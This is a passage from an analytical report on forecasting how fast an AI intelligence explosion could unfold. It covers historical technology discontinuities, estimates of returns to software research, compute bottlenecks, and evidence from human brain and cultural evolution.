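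Yudkowsky replies that once instruments become the constraint, investment will move to improving them. He concedes that building them still takes time, and compares this delay to the effect of delayed neutrons in a reactor. He also suggested that if AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed, though he was describing a far more capable AI.

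By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He expected AI to improve its algorithms or spread onto existing hardware, because chip factories take too long. Either route would avoid the delay from factories, but AI would still need to run experiments.

His argument also implies that faster researchers are worth more than additional ones, because discoveries build on one another. He notes that Intel could have doubled its research staff, with some strain, but did not do so to get new chip generations twice as fast. If he is right, the λ that economists infer from growing numbers of researchers is too low for AI that thinks faster, though it may suit AI that is run as more copies.

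### How AI Impacts measured sudden jumps

Cost curves are also evidence about whether takeoff would be abrupt. Christiano expects gradual progress partly because most technologies have improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collects exceptions to find out how often they occur.

The study measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For example, if a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year and someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The study counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

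Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. The table draws on the study and on Grace's (2020) account of the circumstances of these events in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | Measure | Jump (years) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
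| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition; a commercial failure |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
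| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 | New physics and a vast project |
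| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | A missile must fly fast to fly that far |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Several of these jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners. Aircraft speed then improved for 16 years before aircraft had the range to cross, so this progress did not appear in the record for ocean crossings. Similarly, someone who tracked rockets separately could have predicted the jump in missile speed. AI research could follow this pattern if several abilities improved steadily but AI could not work alone until the weakest of them was good enough.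 A forecaster should therefore track the separate abilities as well as the final outcome.

Other jumps reflected what people wanted to build more than what had become possible. Engineers could perhaps have fired a shell 25 miles up before 1918, but a gun with such a small payload and such poor accuracy had little military use. Trends in single product features, such as ship size, had far more jumps than other measures.

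The size of a jump also depends on the expected curve. Royal Navy ships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13. Builders then took some forty years to exceed the ship on many measures.

For takeoff speed, changes in the pace of progress may matter more than the jumps themselves. Grace found a fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster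 progress, and the recent acceleration in AI benchmark scores could matter even if no single score jumped.

### The base rate and its limits

Each trend had an average of about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or roughly a 1 per cent chance of one per decade. These jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. The rate is probably too high for technology in general because the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some of which came from a bounty and from image searches for abrupt graphs, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound.

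The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to look for jumps. He judged that 12 had made a big jump, and assumed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That gives 4 in 50, compared with 12 in 38 in the AI Impacts study. He also arrived at about 0.1 per cent a year, but this agreement is weak support because his figure depends on his judgements and the assumed third.

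Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts study had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, was not ten years ahead of its predecessors, though the trend before it covered only two years of competition.

The rate of jumps in one trend is also a poor guide to AI as a whole, because people measure AI in many ways. With 100 independent measures, each with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a large jump, the chance that at least one jumps within a decade is about 63 per cent. The base rate is useful only for a measure the forecaster names in advance.

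Astral Codex Ten reports Yudkowsky's objection that progress often looks gradual only in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to Tokugawa Japan. Smooth progress in a laboratory's own measurements would give little warning to a government that wasn't following them.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them very hard to achieve in a fast-moving field. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a ten-year jump would require a sudden improvement of about 59,000-fold. A takeoff could therefore multiply efficiency a thousandfold within a year and still not count as a jump in AI Impacts' study. In the discussion of Sempere's 2020 post, one commenter estimated that a secret project with 10,000 times the budget of existing ones would be slightly less than four years ahead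 of the trend in training compute. Sempere adds that his rates might apply only while people do the research.

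## Estimating returns to research in software and AI

AI research is largely software research, so the closest past cases are programs that people have improved for years, such as chess engines and image classifiers. Forecasters estimate the returns to research (r) from the few programs that have records of both progress and the effort behind it. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, r must exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up.

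In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's law of research to computer chess and four other kinds of software. Most of the AI estimates discussed below start from their results or follow their method.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute a newer program needs to match an older one. The estimate depends on the test, because some innovations save more compute on large problems than on small ones, and the compute needed may fall faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad one.

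It also matters whether better software reduces the compute needed to train a system or to run it. A fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only if each one needs less compute to run, but Epoch AI notes that its computer vision data measure training efficiency. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running efficiency tend to improve together. In OpenAI's measurements of image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16.

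Neither kind of efficiency measures new abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore uses one elasticity for how much improved technology raises the AI research done per unit of compute, and another for how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Estimates of r from efficiency data cover only the first effect.

Research effort is at least as hard to measure. For chess, a forecaster could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, so it gives a lower r, as counting only Intel's research did for chips.

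The chosen measure of effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure does.

### A chess engine with daily records

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how many Elo rating points each new version gains. They have also measured how many points extra computing time adds, which implies that a gain of 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where contributors try out changes. Their dataset has 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, along with daily figures for effort.

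They added random shocks to Jones's law and looked for the parameters that made the observed history most likely. The shocks had to include occasional upward jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The best fit was a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. At that λ, doubling the number of tests made progress about 31 per cent faster. The estimate of r is a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, which is weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

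Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of tests (23 per cent) would have given a very different r of 2.4. The division assumes that effort has grown steadily for a long time, but in a young project cumulative effort grows much faster than yearly effort. The estimates for chips and crops use the same shortcut, but research in those industries had been growing for decades.

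Effort helped to predict progress in Stockfish (p = 0.004), but only slightly when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. Some of the correlation may arise because contributors run more tests when the engine is improving quickly. The measure has another limitation for AI forecasts. It counts tests, so it doesn't show how much extra programmers would have added to progress with the same number of tests.

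### Four fields with one observation each

In other fields, the only record of progress is often an average growth rate over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian estimation. They began with a deliberately vague distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that single growth rate. They measured effort by counting the different authors who had published on the subject, as listed in OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

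| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

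All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The SAT solver estimate also has the weakest data. Its doubling time is based on the usual two-year doubling for hardware and a paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

A single observation can't show whether Jones's law fits a field, so these intervals don't account for the possibility that the law is wrong. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the chess result. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, instead uses a default r of 1.25 for software, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the drag, so its central forecast starts above the threshold even though the best-measured case is below it.

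### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

In Jones's law, the growth rate of efficiency is k R^λ A^(−β). If that rate is constant while research effort R keeps growing, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). Writing g_A and g_R for the two growth rates, this means

λ g_R = β g_A, so λ/β = g_A/g_R

Every pair of exponents with the right ratio fits such data equally well, as in the earlier example of chips.

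To separate the exponents, a forecaster needs a period when the growth rate of effort changed, such as a hiring surge or a funding cut. If effort suddenly doubles, the rate of progress immediately doubles when λ is 1 but rises by only 41 per cent when λ is 0.5. The forecaster can then estimate the drag from how quickly the gain wears off. Stockfish allowed separate estimates because its test counts and its efficiency were only loosely correlated.

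In the US productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three uncorrelated observations would. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The computer vision results have the same problem. The 90 per cent intervals span a factor of three for r, but 18 for β and 21 for λ.

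The value of λ matters for takeoff speed because automation would suddenly increase research effort. If effort rose a hundredfold, progress would become 100 times as fast with a λ of 1, but only six times as fast with the λ of 0.39 estimated for chess. A forecaster who knew r exactly still could not tell which speedup to expect.

### From published software to AI companies

Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. One of their estimates is easy to reproduce. Across many classes of algorithm, the median improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold. In continuous rates this gives

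- efficiency: ln 1.28 ≈ 24.7 per cent a year
- effort: between ln 12 / 44 ≈ 5.6 and ln 25 / 44 ≈ 7.3 per cent a year
- r: between 24.7 / 7.3 ≈ 3.4 and 24.7 / 5.6 ≈ 4.4

Eth and Davidson round this to 4 and advise treating the estimate with great caution. Most programmers don't do research on algorithms, and the calculation uses the same division that gave an answer three times too high for Stockfish.

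Eth and Davidson put more weight on the r of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it upwards. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better software around the model, multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4 for AI software. Both doublings are judgements, and they include the extra progress but not the growing number of people who worked on it. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while compute was growing. The evidence that software progress outpaced research effort in the past is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would do so with constant hardware.

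Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also applied the Bayesian method to language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports their central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. According to its calculations, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back.

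Ho and Whitfill trust these numbers less. The ranges include values on both sides of 1, and the effort measure counts papers published in each field, so it misses ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came largely from work in computer vision.

Their alternative was to measure inputs inside a company, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. The method resembles one in Cunningham and colleagues, who weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (about 3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold). Compute accounted for roughly two thirds of the spending, and algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year (threefold). Then

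g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, and r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This estimate leaves out university research, which OpenAI also draws on. Inputs to university research have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. The estimated r for language models is well above the threshold when based on paper counts and almost exactly at it when based on company inputs.

In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used research spending to argue that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. With λ set to 1, they imply a β of about 1.05, so the percentage progress from a given research effort falls by about two thirds every year. But that β is within measurement error of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so rising research spending does not by itself rule out such acceleration.

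### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Published estimates of that growth differ by a large factor.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Algorithms in general, large problems (median) | 1.3-fold |
| Image recognition, training, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) | 1.7-fold |
| Image recognition, training, 2012–2022 (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold |
| Language models, training algorithms (rate cited by Anthropic) | 2.8-fold |
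| AI software in general (Eth and Davidson) | about 4-fold |
| Language models, training algorithms and later enhancements (the 2.8-fold rate times Anthropic's informal estimate of 3-fold for enhancements) | 8.4-fold |
| The whole AI software stack (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold |

Much of the spread in estimates of r comes from what each one includes. The tenfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, covers far more than training algorithms. Dividing it by OpenAI's input growth gives an r of 2.0 instead of 0.96. The comparison is fair only if the input figure covers everyone who works on the stack, including outside suppliers of training data and tools.

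Efficiency gains can also depend on how much compute a model uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual innovations in small models and surveyed the literature, which explained less than a hundredfold gain. When they included innovations whose advantage grows with scale, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold. The most important of these was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, to transformers, the design behind current language models.

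A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. If the same research effort produced both, r would be less than half as large for small models as for the largest ones. A loop running on fixed compute could still produce new methods that work well at the largest existing scale. But it would no longer benefit from old methods becoming more valuable as training runs grow, which accounts for part of the measured progress.

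### The compute bottleneck

How much research effort rises when AI multiplies labour but compute stays fixed depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is cognitive labour by people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions when σ is close to zero, and become nearly interchangeable when it is large. When σ = 1, the function becomes R = K^γ L^(1−γ).

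In this example, K, L and R all start at 1, so γ is compute's initial share of research spending. We assume that share is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do. AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed.

With σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and

R = 1 / (0.667 + 0.333/100) ≈ 1.49

With σ = 1,

R = 100^(1/3) ≈ 4.64

A hundred times as much labour therefore raises research effort by about half when σ is 0.5, and almost fivefold in the other case. Even unlimited labour could raise it to only 1.5 times its starting level when σ is 0.5. The table also includes a case in which compute and labour can easily replace each other, and one in which compute has a smaller share.

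| Compute's initial share | R with σ = 0.5 | R with σ = 1 | R with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Two thirds | 1.49 | 4.6 | 16 |

If λ is below 1, the pace of progress changes by less than R does. With the λ of 0.39 estimated for chess and a compute share of two thirds, progress becomes about 17 per cent faster if σ = 0.5 and about 80 per cent faster if σ = 1.

The loop gain in the growth law depends on how much extra labour adds to research effort. At the start, 1 per cent more labour adds a third of a per cent. With σ = 1 this elasticity stays constant, so r would have to exceed 3 for self-sustaining acceleration. With σ = 0.5 the elasticity falls to 0.005 by the time labour has grown a hundredfold, and the loop provides almost no amplification. With σ = 2 it rises to 0.83 after the same growth and continues towards 1, so the threshold for r falls back towards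 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the general conditions for explosive growth. When σ is below 1, growth with fixed compute is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, partly because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

The value of σ matters more than most of the disagreement about r. With σ = 1 and compute's share at two thirds, the loop gain is only 0.63 for an r of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and 0.67 for the r of 2.0 from tenfold yearly efficiency growth. If σ is well above 1, the same estimates could support an explosion once AI does most of the research.

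### What companies' spending shows about substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. If a company minimises its research costs, a 10 per cent rise in the cost of labour relative to compute should raise its compute per researcher by about σ times 10 per cent. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

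Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose steeply. These changes give an estimated σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

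The two versions give opposite answers on whether an explosion on fixed compute is possible, and both have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data reveal little about how companies respond when that number changes. If the version with raw compute were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should have left σ roughly unchanged, but it moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. A forecaster should give substantial weight to values of σ on both sides of 1.

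### Whether research can shift to cheaper experiments

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get around much of the compute bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone in the field with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't apply to experiments at the frontier. Algorithmic progress improves the largest training runs and the experiments in the same proportion, so a company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before. The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can find the next improvement using models far below the frontier.

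In favour of small experiments, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If researchers can always extrapolate from a thousandth of the scale, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that such a constant multiplier does not change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that useful experiments kept shrinking relative to frontier models.

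Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is also easier than finding out which new design will work best at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor was much smaller in small models than in large ones, which suggests why. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed for similar reasons.

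Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI systems could find bugs before a run starts, choose tests more carefully, stop each run as soon as it has given its main result and analyse the results in greater depth. Research could also move towards prompting, fine-tuning and the software around models, which need little compute. These are good reasons to expect σ to be above zero, but they don't show that it is above 1, because these ways of saving compute may run out. Fixed hardware could also make ideas harder to find than the historical record implies, since each increase in compute has so far given researchers new easy discoveries to make.

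### Experiments that would measure the missing numbers

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and that experiments would now add more. They propose, among other experiments, randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they improve the algorithms. The same design could also vary AI labour, with one group of teams given ordinary budgets, a second given ten times the AI labour, a third ten times the compute, and a fourth ten times both.

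The teams with ten times the labour and compute would have ten times the research effort whatever σ is, so their results could be used to estimate λ. The results of the teams with ten times the labour alone could then be used to estimate σ. If compute's share is two thirds, the research effort of these teams would rise 1.4-fold with σ = 0.5, 2.2-fold with σ = 1 and 3-fold with σ = 2. With a λ of 0.39, they would progress 15, 35 or 53 per cent faster than the ordinary teams. Many teams would be needed to tell these outcomes apart, because a few lucky discoveries could easily produce such differences.

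A study like this could still mislead about a whole company, because a million AI researchers might crowd into the same few problems, while ten teams can work on different ones. A forecaster who applied the measured λ to a millionfold increase in labour would be extrapolating far beyond the tenfold increase the study tested. Jones's law also sets no limit on how much research can run in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though real experiments take time to finish.

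Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones, which bears on the argument over cheaper experiments. Another proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. If much of it does, they would consider an explosion driven by software alone less likely. Only a few companies could carry out tests at the frontier, because these need a frontier-sized training run.

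Those companies could improve the estimates without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on experimental compute by research area and over time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends reporting how research spending is divided between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Even a few years of these figures would replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data, and would show whether companies with more AI labour have been spending less on experiments or more.

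## Using evolution, brains and culture

The estimates of research returns in industry and software are based on work by people whose intelligence stayed about the same while their numbers, tools and budgets grew. In a takeoff, the researchers would also become more intelligent. Evolution is the only process known to have raised intelligence from an ape's level to a human's, so forecasters look to it for evidence on whether each further gain in intelligence takes more work than the last.

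### What hominid brains imply about returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the timing of human evolution to infer how intelligence grew with cumulative selection. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, through random mutation and recombination without foresight. If each improvement in hominid brains had needed ten times as much selection as the last, progress should have slowed drastically. He thinks fossil brain sizes, tools, campfires and throats suited to speech instead suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. He concludes that intelligence rose linearly with cumulative selection, or somewhat faster.

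Human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though they consume about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If the benefits of extra thinking had fallen quickly, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, just as a household with enough light spends less on lighting when bulbs improve. Better brain design must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This counts against any rule that a steady rise in ability always takes exponentially more hardware, since hominids managed with a fourfold increase. But it doesn't show how ability scales with brain size, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work.

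Yudkowsky then asks what happens if the mind being improved also does the improving. Let P be the total selection or design effort so far and I the resulting intelligence, with I proportional to P^r. In evolution, effort comes from outside at a roughly steady rate. In a self-improving AI, the rate of effort would be proportional to I, which gives

dI/dt = (constant) × I^(2 − 1/r)

This is the closed research loop again, with λ = 1 and β = 1/r. If r is 1, as in the linear reading, growth is exactly exponential. If r is 1.2, the exponent is about 1.17 and growth is hyperbolic.

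He thinks selection on intelligence probably intensified as hominids came to compete more with their brains, so some of the acceleration reflects stronger selection rather than better returns. Allowing for this lowers his estimate from "moderately superlinear" towards linear, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Exponential growth could still be very fast if each round of improvement took days, but he argues for that speed on other grounds, such as how much better an AI could use existing computers. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so a trend that is linear when measured in brain volume could curve either way when measured in research ability.

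Yudkowsky uses two results from population genetics to argue that selection did not intensify enough to hide steeply falling returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of half a million, a mutation with an s of 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. If s is 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years at 25 years per generation. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen steeply, brain evolution would therefore nearly have stopped.

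This calculation sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit of each mutation, not for the gain in ability. Yudkowsky accepts that the two could diverge if, for example, everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. Competition between rivals could have the same effect. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis as one of two main explanations for runaway brain growth. If individuals gained by outwitting one another, being slightly cleverer than a rival could bring a large reward even when it added little to anyone's ability to make things. Being slightly ahead brings no such reward in solving a research problem, so the argument from hominids to AI has a serious gap.

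Yudkowsky also argues that human engineers should find the path easier than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels, for instance, are rare in biology because half a wheel is useless. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This inference is strongest for an AI built like a hominid brain. He allows that engineers might instead match *Homo erectus* on most tasks with unrelated methods that don't extend to human abilities, as chess programs did for chess.

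### What selection favoured

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Paul Christiano's reply that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because a chimpanzee's success depends largely on other abilities. Selection had hardly favoured changes that improve tool design, so simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at it. Humans are still better at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by much less than a comparison of their technology suggests, so the jump in usefulness from ape to human overstates the jump in ability.

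AI developers, in contrast, choose what to train for. Christiano expects that if they optimise systems for reasoning and research from the start, a system with roughly a chimpanzee's overall ability would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, so economic value would rise earlier and more smoothly.

His reply addresses the abruptness of the change, but it also weakens the estimate of returns. When selection began to favour cognition, it could use easy improvements that had long been available. Hominid progress may therefore resemble the early years of a new research field, when returns are unusually high. An AI company that has optimised for research ability for years has already used up many of its easy improvements.

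The crux is how well developers target research ability. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* includes the response that such changes obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that the real question is whether people would fail to find the equivalent changes to AI. People might miss them if research ability were mostly a by-product of training for something else. A forecaster can look at what happens when a company first trains directly for a research skill. A large gain from little effort would mean that developers had missed easy improvements.

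### Culture as the thing that accumulated

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the human advantage over chimpanzees to knowledge accumulated through culture. People copy skills from one another and add to them, until a group has tools and methods that nobody could invent alone in a lifetime.

Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, where people stopped making bone tools after rising seas had cut the island off. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he explained the loss with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population has more chances to produce a better one. If L is the average loss in copying, S is the spread of the results and N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

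−L + S (0.58 + ln N)

Skill declines if the population N is below e^(L/S − 0.58). This critical population is about 1,700 for a simple skill with L equal to 8S, and about 4,500 for a harder one with L equal to 9S. The densities Kremer used imply that Tasmania had about 1,300 to 5,200 people, so an isolated population of that size could plausibly keep simple skills and lose harder ones.

Archaeologists dispute this explanation. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanian tools were adequate for local conditions, in which case people may have dropped tools they no longer needed. Comparisons of population size and toolkits in other societies have given mixed results. Even if Henrich is right, his model does not support a strong growth law, because skill rises only with the logarithm of population, whereas in Kremer's model the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to population.

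If culture explains most of the gap, crossing the threshold for accumulating it may have been a one-time gain. AI systems that learn from human writing start past that threshold, and better algorithms might not bring another gain of the same size. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have fully crossed it, because people can't copy a complete skill from one head to another and AI systems might be able to. He also points out that printing brought large gains long after speech and writing. But he considers the possibility that going from no accumulation to a little matters more than going from a little to a lot, and he admits that raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

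In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope uses the cultural explanation to argue that AI need not repeat the human jump. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture removed that obstacle, and progress sped up suddenly. AI developers already pass data, code and methods from one model to the next, so Pope sees no comparable obstacle left to remove. A smaller obstacle may remain, because a model often keeps nothing it learns during a task unless someone saves it for later use or trains a model on it.

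### The loop between brains and culture

Brains and culture may have driven each other. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, turned this idea into an explicit feedback model with three main assumptions:

- Larger brains are costly, because they need more energy, take longer to develop and make birth harder.
- Larger brains can store and manage more useful knowledge.
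- Useful knowledge improves survival or reproduction, and individuals can get it by their own trial and error or by learning from others.

Knowledge can also let the environment support more people, which gives each learner more people to copy. When knowledge builds up over generations, selection favours brains that are better at learning and storing it. Those brains then accumulate more knowledge, and childhood lengthens to leave more time for learning.

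The loop runs away only under narrow conditions. Individuals must copy accurately enough for learning from others to beat working things out alone. They also need access to many people with different amounts of knowledge, and the ability to identify the better-informed ones. In their environment, the benefits of knowledge must outweigh the burden of maintaining the brain that holds it. The loop is also hard to start, because copying is useless until somebody has discovered something worth copying. Accurate copying plays much the same role here as Burtsev's "operational closure", the fraction of potential gains that reaches the next generation of AI.

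A species that has come to depend heavily on social learning must also maintain its supply of knowledge. In the model, brains evolve back towards smaller sizes if copying becomes less accurate or knowledge less accessible. If brain size reaches a biological limit, knowledge can still grow through division of labour, formal schooling and longer education. If one link in an AI feedback loop saturates, forecasters should therefore check whether progress can continue through another.

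Muthukrishna and colleagues also simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals who have small brains and no knowledge. Group size, learning methods and the length of childhood then evolve together. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) ran separate simulations and found that runaway growth is plausible if a social species occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours. It was more likely when some behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

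The simulations show that such a loop could have worked, but they do not measure its strength in our ancestors. Comparisons between living species can test some of the links in the loop. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes one such comparison, by Street and colleagues, of 184 primate species in 55 genera. Such data can show whether species that learn more from one another tend to have larger brains, but they can't provide a second example of the runaway growth seen in humans.

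A runaway feedback loop can also be slow. If hominid brains tripled in size in three million years, they grew by an average of about 0.00004 per cent a year. Each round of the loop took a human generation, and a useful mutation took hundreds of generations to spread.

### Bacteria that keep improving more slowly

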